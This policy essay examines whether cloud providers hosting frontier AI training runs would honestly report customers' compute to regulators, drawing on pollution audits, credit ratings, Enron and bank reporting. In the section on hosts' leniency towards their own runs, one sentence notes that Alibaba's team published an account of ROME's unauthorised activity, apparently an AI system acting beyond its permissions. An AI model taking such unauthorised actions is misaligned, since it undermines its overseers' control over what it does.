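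A host would use records like these to check a developer's account of a training run. The records were good enough to support a specific allegation, but Smith didn't claim that they had prompted the review. He thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not obtain under its privacy commitments. A host's billing records may likewise help a regulator investigate an unreported run it already suspects, but be much less useful for raising that suspicion in the first place.

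None of this shows that Microsoft knew about the surveillance and kept quiet to protect its income. But Smith told employees that privacy has "business value" because customers need to trust the company. So a host can have a commercial reason not to look closely, even if it would act honestly on whatever it found.

Some of the pressure on Microsoft came from its own staff. According to The New Arab, a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over the company's work for Israel. In February, months before the *Guardian*'s article, the Associated Press had also reported on the Israeli military's use of Azure. Staff who object can make concealment harder, but a regulator can't count on them to risk their jobs or arrest.

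Microsoft's decision may only have moved the data. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the *Guardian*'s request for comment, and the EFF, a digital rights group, says Amazon never acknowledged the EFF's request either. If only one host enforces its terms, it may lose the customer without stopping the conduct, which gives it another reason to stay silent. If every host had the same duty to report, the customer would gain less by leaving.

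### Megaspeed, its customer and its supplier

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based host, rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other customers. The US government allowed such rentals for years (Hindustan Times, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling*). Since 2024, it has been investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted restricted chips to China.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, including Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) quotes the filing as citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. That wording covers what the companies might do as well as what they have done, so it isn't a finding that they diverted chips. Megaspeed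 and Alibaba deny any diversion.

An unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* said that Apex, Megaspeed's customer, had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity, in return for a pledge over some of their assets. Corporate filings show that Apex has a legal claim of undisclosed size on Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024. The source called such prepayments common in the industry, but they give a host more to lose than future profit, because a customer it reports may also be a creditor with a claim on its data centres.

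Nvidia, the chip supplier, had its own reasons to check on Megaspeed. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official chronology from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

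Huang explained the "no sell" decision to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026. He testified that Nvidia had sent a team to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, which found no evidence of diversion. But some chips were still in their boxes, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect all the chips, according to the Malaysian outlet Malaysiakini's *Nvidia*. When Nvidia's general counsel learned of this, he stopped sales to Megaspeed. Huang said he heard about that decision only later. He maintained that his public statements had been truthful, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

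The inspectors may well have found no evidence and also been unable to look in every box. A report that mentioned only the first fact would be accurate but would mislead a regulator. Megaspeed went further in a statement in NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*, saying that visits by Nvidia and by American and Malaysian authorities showed it to be "a compliant and legitimate company".

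Huang also testified that he had been in a personal relationship with Megaspeed's former head from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. There is no public evidence that the relationship changed what Nvidia told the government, but a regulator would not find this conflict of interest by looking at contracts or shareholdings.

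The most specific public evidence of restricted chips in China came from a lender's filing. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a Shanghai data centre with ties to the same former executive. A company there had offered a rack of 72 Nvidia chips as security for a loan, and the filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and identified the manufacturer and model, which had never been legal to ship to China without a licence. How the rack got there is unknown, and nothing in the report shows that Megaspeed supplied it. Because a lender wants an accurate description of its collateral, whatever the borrower or chip supplier would prefer, records like these could raise the chance of catching a host that stays silent.

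### Strictness towards a rival

A host would find it hard to invent chip-hours for a rival, because the rival has its own copy of the invoices. The host has more freedom with estimates. If the host in the running example had no direct measurement of utilisation, it could defend a figure of either 35% or 40%. It could assume 40% for a competitor, which would put the run over the American threshold, and 35% for a company it partly owns, which would keep an identical run under the threshold.

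A host could also ask a rival for more documents, or hold back chips on the pretext of verifying the rival's declaration. A developer in a close race might mind a two-week delay more than the report itself.

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX shows how hard such a decision is to judge from outside. In June 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool that offered OpenAI's models among others, for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI supplied models rather than chips, but like a conflicted host it had to decide whether a competitor could be trusted to follow its rules.

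OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives compliance as the reason for cancelling Cursor's contract. OpenAI says that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke its contract after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also wanted more certainty about how customers would use its next model, Astra. Its contract with Cursor allowed only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed. It did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any terms, and it spoke warmly of Cursor's team.

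OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive. SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with products such as OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and had already been training a model jointly with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, treats the withdrawal as a competitive move that strengthens Codex. It also notes that programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts.

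Both explanations may be true. The purchase gave OpenAI more reason both to worry about misuse and to want Cursor weakened, and OpenAI would probably have announced the same decision in the same words whichever reason mattered more. Outsiders could get some evidence of which did by checking whether OpenAI had kept supplying a company that had a similar record but did not compete with it. A regulator assessing a host's complaint about a rival would need to make the same comparison, so it would have to see the cases the host chose not to report.

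### What a competitor could learn from the records

A host's usage records can reveal a good deal about a developer's plans, even if the host never reads a line of its code. The total computation gives a rough idea of the model's size. With the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, a competitor needs only to guess how many tokens the developer uses for each parameter. If it guesses 20, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP implies

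parameters = √(10²⁶ / (6 × 20)) ≈ 0.9 trillion.

If the true ratio were 10, the model would have about 1.3 trillion parameters, and at 40 about 0.65 trillion, so even a poor guess at the ratio gives a usable estimate. If the model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the estimate counts only those. A larger model costs more to run, so the competitor can also estimate how low the developer could set its prices.

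The timing of a training run may be more valuable to a competitor than its size. A change in power use and outside traffic may show that the developer has moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning. If the developer then sets aside new chips for serving users, a launch may be close, and a competitor that knew this could bring its own release forward. Repeated restarts would suggest that the run was having problems, and reservations for future years would show how much demand the developer expected.

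A host already gets some of this information by supplying the chips. One company in the FTC's study valued its partnership as a "crystal ball". A monitoring duty would add to this information, because the host might collect more detailed telemetry, keep it for longer and ask customers to declare what each job was for.

Customers already worry about data that a supplier keeps for safety reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic began retaining some customer data from its Fable model, which it says it does only to detect misuse. Some large companies have since restricted which AI models their employees may use because they fear that developers will train on their confidential information, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI and Anthropic also collect metadata, or usage records.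 OpenAI says it uses these only to understand how customers use its services, and Anthropic says it combines and anonymises them. The article gives no evidence of misuse, but it suggests that promising to use data only for a stated purpose may not be enough to reassure customers.

Amazon's online marketplace is a closer parallel, because Amazon runs the site and also sells its own goods there alongside other companies. In July 2019, the EU opened an investigation into whether Amazon was using sellers' non-public data to benefit its own retail business. It reached a preliminary view against the company in November 2020, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022). The case ended in December 2022 with legally binding commitments from Amazon, so the Commission never made a final finding that the company had broken the law.

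Amazon's settlement with the Commission bars both the company and its software from analysing sellers' non-public data, according to Malay Mail (2022). It was sensible to cover software, because a program that sets prices or orders stock can exploit a competitor's sales figures without any employee seeing them. A cloud company's planning software could do much the same with a developer's usage records. This concern can arise even if the data never leaves the host. The Commission took more than three years to settle the matter, which is longer than most frontier models stay competitive.

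### Leniency towards the host's own runs

The Amazon case also covered how a company treats itself under rules it applies to others. Amazon chooses which seller's offer appears in the "Buy Box", the most prominent place on a product page, and its own retail business competes for that place. The Commission worried that this choice might be biased, and Amazon agreed to treat all sellers equally. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said Amazon could "no longer abuse its dual role", EUbusiness reports.

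A host that trains its own models is both monitor and developer. It could count a customer's series of related jobs as one large run but count its own series as separate experiments that each fall below the reporting threshold. It could accept its own research team's explanation for an unusual pattern but report a customer to the regulator for the same pattern. These decisions would be hard to spot from the host's reports on customers alone.

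The financial temptation is also greater. In the invented example, suppose the $50 billion of shares were a tenth of a developer worth $500 billion. The same 5% fall would cost a sole owner $25 billion. Under the simple formula, the penalty would have to exceed $250 billion at a 10% chance of detection, and nearly $36 billion even at 70%. Detection is probably less likely as well, because there is no outside customer with its own invoices and no investor on the other side of the contract. A self-hosting company can still disclose something embarrassing, as Alibaba's team did when it published its account of ROME's unauthorised activity, but outsiders cannot know what other companies have withheld.

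### Why a conflicted host might still report honestly

In most cases, a host would lose nothing by reporting honestly. Training above a compute threshold is legal, and a developer that has complied with the law has no reason to punish its host for confirming the figures. The losses *m* and *e* arise only when a report reveals a violation. Even a host that owned a tenth of its customer would have no motive to misstate the great majority of its reports.

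A host would also find it hard to keep lying about chip-hours, because the false figure would have to agree with its invoices, the customer's payments and the electricity bill. If the host is a listed company, the same invoices feed into accounts that auditors check. Many people would have to cooperate or fail to notice, and the host would be risking its whole business to protect one contract. A large, diversified company would risk the most, and could better afford to lose the customer.

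A shareholder may also prefer early disclosure. If Amazon discovered that Anthropic had not reported a training run, it might reasonably expect the omission to come out eventually and reduce the value of its stake more than early disclosure would. Amazon and Microsoft own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if trouble at one sent customers to the other, a gain on the second would offset part of their loss on the first.

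Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit is evidence for this view. The company cut off some services to part of a defence ministry, used records that did not expose the customer's content, and publicly acknowledged finding evidence for parts of a newspaper's story when it could have simply denied the story. But it acted only after the story appeared, so the case is better evidence of how a host behaves under scrutiny than of how it behaves without it.

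The argument is strongest for facts that someone else also records, such as the number of chips and the hours of use. It is much weaker for the host's choice of utilisation, its reading of an ambiguous signal or its decision that a customer isn't suspicious enough to report. It hardly applies to self-hosting, because the same company orders the chips, runs them and writes all the records.

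## Do paid monitors in other industries report honestly?

Pollution auditors, credit rating agencies, accountants and banks all have to report on companies or people who pay them, and researchers have measured how well some of them do it. None of these monitors is in quite the same position as a cloud provider, but their record is better evidence than an invented example.

### When private gatekeepers can prevent wrongdoing

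Legal scholars call such monitors gatekeepers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who won't sign a company's accounts, for example, can stop it from selling shares. Kraakman thought such liability was likely to work only under four conditions:

- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves are not enough to deter them.
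- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent the misconduct.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Hosts meet most of these conditions. A fine for an undeclared training run deters little if the regulator never learns of the run. Hosts gain almost nothing by looking for such runs, and their privacy promises give them a commercial reason not to. They could still detect many of them with little effort, because their billing systems already record the basic facts.

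The condition in doubt is whether hosts can reliably prevent misconduct. They can withhold chips, but a developer that one host turns away may find another or build its own data centre. A host that owns shares in the developer may also not want to turn it away.

A host would also report more often than it refuses, and the two duties create different incentives. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, considers a government that raises its fines for wrongdoers but catches fewer of them. A gatekeeper who has to block wrongdoing then has less reason to be careful, because fewer of its own failures come to light. A gatekeeper who has to report could have more reason or less, because each report now exposes the wrongdoer to a larger fine and so deters more. A government therefore can't assume that heavy fines for developers will make hosts watch them more closely.

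### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid monitors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

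Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

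Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. Some auditors had evidently skipped some of the measurements. The colleges rechecked a sample of these plants and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

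The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely closed plants that were slightly over the limit but often threatened to close, or cut off, those at more than ten times the limit. Similarly, even accurate reports from hosts would give developers little reason to change their behavior if a regulator did nothing about the violations reported.

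Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each one. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could go on inventing readings. If auditors were back-checked but not randomly assigned, those with a reputation for leniency would still get more work.

Gujarat later adopted only some of these reforms. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, but by 2019 its officials still read through the audit reports instead of doing on-site back-checks. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives any measurement of how honest the reports have been since.

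Random assignment would be hard to use with hosts. In 2009 there were 42 audit firms, and most could have visited any plant. A host reports on a training run because the run is in its building, so the regulator can't randomly assign a different host, though it could randomly assign an outside inspector.

Central payment would probably work less well with hosts than it did with auditors in Gujarat, where the fee was most or all of what an auditor could honestly earn from a plant. A host might receive a few million dollars from a public fund for monitoring and still depend on the developer for a rental contract worth billions a year.

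Back-checks seem to carry over best to cloud computing. Pollution changes daily, so an honest auditor's reading may differ from one taken ten days later, whereas the number of chip-hours a customer used last March should never change. But the colleges in Gujarat took their own samples at the plant, while an inspector who only reread the cloud provider's logs would repeat any falsehood in them.

The false readings in Gujarat were also easy to spot when viewed together, because so many clustered just under the limit. There are too few frontier runs for a similar cluster to show up just under a compute threshold.

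### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between these dates to study how ratings depend on who pays for them. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

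When only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the bonds or the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, so the payment model is the likely cause. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974.

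This effect is small compared with the fabrication in Gujarat. But S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had only been correcting ratings that were generally too harsh, the rise would not have been limited to these bonds.

A small bias could still matter in hosts' reports, because a difference of a couple of percentage points in utilisation can determine whether a training run like the running example crosses the American threshold.

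The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage securities central to the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is evidence that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but they could still have rated all of them too highly. Similarly, a cloud provider that understated every customer's computation by a tenth would rank training runs correctly by size, but some would wrongly fall below the threshold.

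Charging investors doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold less capital against a bond with a good rating, so they profit when a high-yield bond gets one. Similarly, if the government or a group of rival developers paid a host for its reports, the host might slant them to suit whoever was paying.

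Ownership can affect ratings separately from fees. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) examined Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Compared with S&P, Moody's gave better ratings to companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference was greater for investments that were larger or had been held longer. Nvidia is in a similar position when it owns shares in both CoreWeave and CoreWeave's customer OpenAI. Amazon owns part of Anthropic directly, so its incentive to be lenient is probably at least as strong.

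The length of the relationship seems to matter too. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with an agency for longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. He suggests they may have learned to game the process. Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon run into the 2030s, which would give both sides plenty of time to learn which activity a monitoring system doesn't detect.

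All this evidence is about judgements, so it bears more on a host's estimate of utilisation than on its count of chip-hours.

### Accountants who sold consulting

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. According to Huang, the legal scholar John Coffee blamed the growing conflict between the auditor's roles as a watchdog and as a seller of services to the same client. *Gatekeeper Failures*, Fox's review of Coffee's book, describes Enron as one of a wave of American scandals in 2001 and 2002, most of which involved companies misleading investors about their future income to keep their share prices up.

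Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose the account. The Houston partners who handled it had much more at stake. This weakens the argument that a large, diversified host can report honestly because no single customer matters much to it, since the customer may still matter a great deal to the people who prepare the report or to their managers.

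Andersen's other clients soon left. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002 for destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. An auditor's signature is worth little once investors stop trusting it. A host sells computing power, which works equally well whether or not the host's reports are honest, so a scandal over a false report would probably harm it less than it would an auditor.

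Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The Act gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers, and it created a body that inspects audit firms and can fine them. The company under audit still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had also asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

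Research on consulting fees is less clear than the Enron case. In 2002, the accounting researchers Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied more than a thousand American companies in financial distress. Auditors who seriously doubt that a company will survive the next year must include a warning in the audit opinion, and companies want to avoid that warning. If consulting fees made auditors lenient, those who earned more of them should have issued fewer warnings, but the researchers found no significant link. They suggested that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation more than the loss of fees.

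Another 2002 study, by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson, did find that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. Later researchers disputed this. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. People notice when a company fails without a warning from its auditor, but an adjustment that makes profits look better may never be discovered. A host's choice of utilisation is more like the profit adjustment, because later events rarely prove it wrong.

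Lawsuits may also be a weaker threat than auditors fear. Shapira (2024) argues in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that American courts should rethink *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), a doctrine that can prevent a company that did wrong from suing the gatekeeper that failed to stop it. A developer that broke the rules would be very unlikely to sue its cloud provider for failing to report it, so the threat of a lawsuit would have to come from the government or from people the model had harmed.

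### Banks that report too much

American banks have to report transactions they suspect of involving money laundering, and the government can fine them if they don't. The usual complaint is that banks report far too much, even though, like hosts, they earn their money from the customers they report on. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

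The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how very high fines can make a bank's reports of suspicious transactions less useful. In his model, a bank examines its customers' transactions and judges how suspicious each one is. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses the reports to decide what to investigate. If it later discovers money laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. With a very low fine, the bank doesn't bother to look or report. As the fine rises, the bank reports its most suspicious cases, which is what the government wants. With a very high fine, the bank reports almost everything to protect itself. The government then can't tell from the reports which transactions the bank found suspicious, and the bank has little reason to examine them carefully.

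Suppose, using invented numbers, hosts run 1,000 large jobs a year, five of which hide a violation, and a regulator has the staff to investigate 20. If the hosts report only the 25 most suspicious jobs, including four of the violations, the regulator will find about three violations a year. If the hosts report all 1,000 without ranking them, the regulator will find one violation every ten years on average.

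Takáts found that American data were consistent with his model. Around the time the US raised its penalties, banks filed many more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering didn't keep pace. He proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report, so that they would file only when they had a real suspicion.

Lower fines would make it harder to deal with a conflicted host. In the invented example of a host that owned shares in its customer, the fine for silence had to exceed $35 billion when the chance of detection was 10%. Hiding a violation would then cost any host $3.5 billion on average. If filing a report took $10,000 of staff time and the host lost nothing else, it would save money on average by reporting every customer with more than a one in 350,000 chance of being in violation. A fine large enough to make the host report its most valuable customer would therefore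 also overwhelm the regulator with reports about other customers. Better detection would avoid this problem by allowing a smaller fine.

Banks also protect themselves by turning customers away. According to Huang, each bank gains by being slightly stricter than its competitors, because suspicious customers then go elsewhere, and eventually all the banks check more than is useful. Some banks have withdrawn from Caribbean countries altogether, leaving ordinary people there with fewer banking services. Hosts might similarly refuse small or foreign developers whose ownership takes effort to verify, especially under the export rule of November 2026, but they would be unlikely to refuse a frontier laboratory with a contract worth billions.

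Some legal scholars nevertheless want other gatekeepers to follow the banks' example. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that would require gatekeepers such as investment banks to report any suspicion of wrongdoing to a regulator, in return for immunity from later lawsuits. Because suspicion alone would trigger the duty, it would be harder for a gatekeeper to escape it by avoiding certain knowledge, and the gatekeeper would have to report before it became too involved with the client. Tuch supports the idea but warns that broad immunity would let a gatekeeper file a report and stop checking, while narrow immunity would mean the duty just adds to its costs. A cloud host with broad immunity could report a vague concern in the first week of a training run and ignore the rest of the run.

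A regulator should be able to read every report about frontier training, because only a handful of developers can afford such runs. If the law also required a report whenever a customer passed a set amount of computation, the host would not have to decide what was suspicious. A much lower threshold, such as the 10²⁴ FLOP that Seferis and Fist suggest for detecting runs that a developer has split up, would bring back the risk of too many reports.

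### Payment, choice and rechecking

The cases differ in who pays the monitor, who chooses it and whether anyone rechecks its work:

| Monitor | Who pays | Who chooses | Rechecked? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old rules | Factory | Factory | Rarely | 29% of readings falsely compliant |
| Gujarat auditors, experiment | Central pool | Random draw | 20% of readings | False compliance down about 80% |
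| S&P before July 1974 | Investors | Investors | Not routinely | Ratings lower than Moody's |
| S&P after July 1974 | Issuer | Issuer | Not routinely | Ratings up by a fifth of a category |
| US auditors since 2002 | Audited company | Independent directors | By inspectors | Not directly comparable |
| US banks | Customer | Customer | By examiners | Too many uninformative reports |
| Host of a frontier run | Developer | Developer | No rule requires it | Little direct evidence |

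S&P's switch is the best evidence on payment, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of who pays from the effect of who chooses the agency. An issuer that pays for its own rating can also take its business to another agency, and Jiang and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as a sign of the issuers' new bargaining power. Payment alone doesn't determine how a monitor behaves, since banks are also paid by the customers they monitor. They depend on those customers as a group, but hardly any single customer's business is worth risking a fine. A host might report on its small customers as a bank would, but favor its largest one as a rating agency might.

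None of these studies isolates the effect of who chooses the monitor. In Gujarat, factories could choose their own auditors, which drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing one honestly. A three-year limit on keeping the same auditor did not prevent this. This suggests that who chooses the auditor matters a good deal, but the experiment changed other things at the same time.

Rechecks may improve reporting even when the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Late in the Gujarat experiment, the colleges back-checked plants that were still under this old arrangement. Audit firms that had recently had a plant back-checked then reported more accurately at these plants, apparently because they realised it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it is encouraging for host monitoring, where a regulator could add rechecks without changing who pays for the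 chips or who picks the data centre.

None of the monitors in the table competes with the companies it reports on the way Google competes with Anthropic, or SpaceX with both. Their record therefore provides a lot of evidence about leniency towards a paying customer, but almost none about whether a host would treat a rival unfairly.

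## Could a neutral host afford to monitor its customers?

A host that built no AI and owned no part of its customers would have no rival to harm and no investment to protect. It would still have to pay for the monitoring and keep its customers. The direct cost of monitoring is small compared with the rent on a frontier cluster, but losing a customer could ruin the host, because specialist hosts borrow heavily to serve a few very large customers.

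### Borrowed money and long contracts

CoreWeave, a listed company that rents out Nvidia chips, publishes enough to show how the business works. In the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, described a typical five-year contract. Most of the cost comes at the start, when CoreWeave builds the cluster with loans, customer prepayments and other company funds. Once the cluster is running, the customer's payments repay the loans. By the end of the contract, CoreWeave should own the cluster free of debt and be able to rent it out again. Its large contracts are mostly "take or pay", which means customers pay for the capacity even if they don't use it.

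If a customer fails in the second year, the host still owes most of the loan and has to find someone else to rent chips that newer models are making obsolete. The rental market can evidently turn well within the life of one contract. In March 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis described a buyers' market for the H100's generation, with more than 100 companies offering chips. In 2026 the risk of being left with unrented chips looked modest. CoreWeave rented out A100 chips, a 2020 design, on a contract that runs into 2029. Rents for its older chips, including the H100's generation, rose by 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026).

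Interest on CoreWeave's loans equaled 23% of its revenue from July to September 2026. The company reported revenue of $3.66 billion, operating income of $207 million, net interest expense of $846 million and a loss of $709 million (CoreWeave, 2026). Its total debt stood at about $46.9 billion, and it has never made a profit, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026).

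Investors disagree about whether this is dangerous. CoreWeave has $132.5 billion of contracted work and aims to make a profit in 2028. Jim Chanos, a short seller who gains if the share price falls, puts its pre-tax return on invested capital at only 2% to 3%. In November 2026 the yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose above 11% of the amount insured, according to Hindustan Times' *CoreWeave shares jump 13% as Q3 revenue rises 168% to $3.7 billion* (2026). If lenders would recover 40% after a default, the usual assumption, that cost implies about an 18% chance of default each year (0.11 ÷ 0.6). The true chance is probably lower, since insurers also charge for bearing the risk. Still, a regulator that needs a host's records for years should not assume that the host will stay in business that long.

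### No rivalry, but still dependent

In the first quarter of 2026, one customer supplied 45% of CoreWeave's revenue and another supplied 20%, according to its quarterly filing (CoreWeave, 2026), which doesn't name them. A year earlier, a single customer supplied 72%. CoreWeave's revenue is slowly becoming less concentrated, but the company says in an annual report excerpted in *Primary documents* that it expects to keep relying on a limited number of top customers.

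Revenue that quarter was about $2.1 billion, so the largest customer paid roughly $940 million. CoreWeave's adjusted operating income, which leaves out interest and some other costs, was $21 million. If costs had stayed the same, losing just over 2% of that customer's business would have eliminated this income.

CoreWeave's customers also help finance it. In November 2026 it expected to receive about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the next three months, and it borrows against its customer contracts. If a host like this cut off its main customer, it would lose the income and weaken the collateral for its loans. Even a report that put the customer in legal trouble might worry the lenders.

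Take-or-pay contracts give the host some protection, because a customer that dislikes a report can't simply stop paying. Committed contracts accounted for 98% of CoreWeave's first-quarter revenue. But the customer can place its next order elsewhere, and new orders are large. CoreWeave signed more than $25 billion of new commitments in the first few weeks of the third quarter.

CoreWeave has other reasons to dislike strict rules. Its filing lists limits on total computing use as a possible threat to demand. It has also begun to sell access to openly released AI models on its own chips, so it competes mildly with the developers it hosts. It expected this business to reach at least $250 million in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, a little over 1% of its forecast for the whole company.

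Nebius, an Amsterdam company that emerged from the break-up of the Russian internet group Yandex, started out with far less debt but still came to depend on a giant customer. In September 2025 it announced a contract to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of computing capacity through 2031. That is about $3.5 billion a year, or 30 times Nebius's 2024 revenue. Nebius planned to pay for the chips with income from the contract and debt secured on it. Serving a frontier customer seems to require a host to tie its finances to that customer, even if the host began with a sound balance sheet.

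### What monitoring would cost

CoreWeave doesn't publish what its largest customers pay per chip-hour, so the $2 per H100-hour used here is an assumption. At that price, the 100,000-chip run's 72 million chip-hours cost $144 million.

CoreWeave's revenue offers a rough check. Chanos calculated that the company earns $9.2 million a year per megawatt of power in use, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). If an H100 and its share of the servers and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, that is about $1.47 per H100 per hour, or $106 million for the run. A new customer would probably pay more, because much of this revenue comes from older contracts and CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter. At $3 an hour, the run would cost $216 million.

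If the host spent $5 million a year on monitoring, it could pay 15 people $250,000 each and have $1.25 million left for software, secure storage and legal advice. That is 3.5% of the rent for the month-long run, but 0.3% of the $1.75 billion the same cluster earns in a full year at $2 an hour. CoreWeave's interest bill averaged $9.2 million a day in the third quarter, so $5 million would cover about 13 hours of it.

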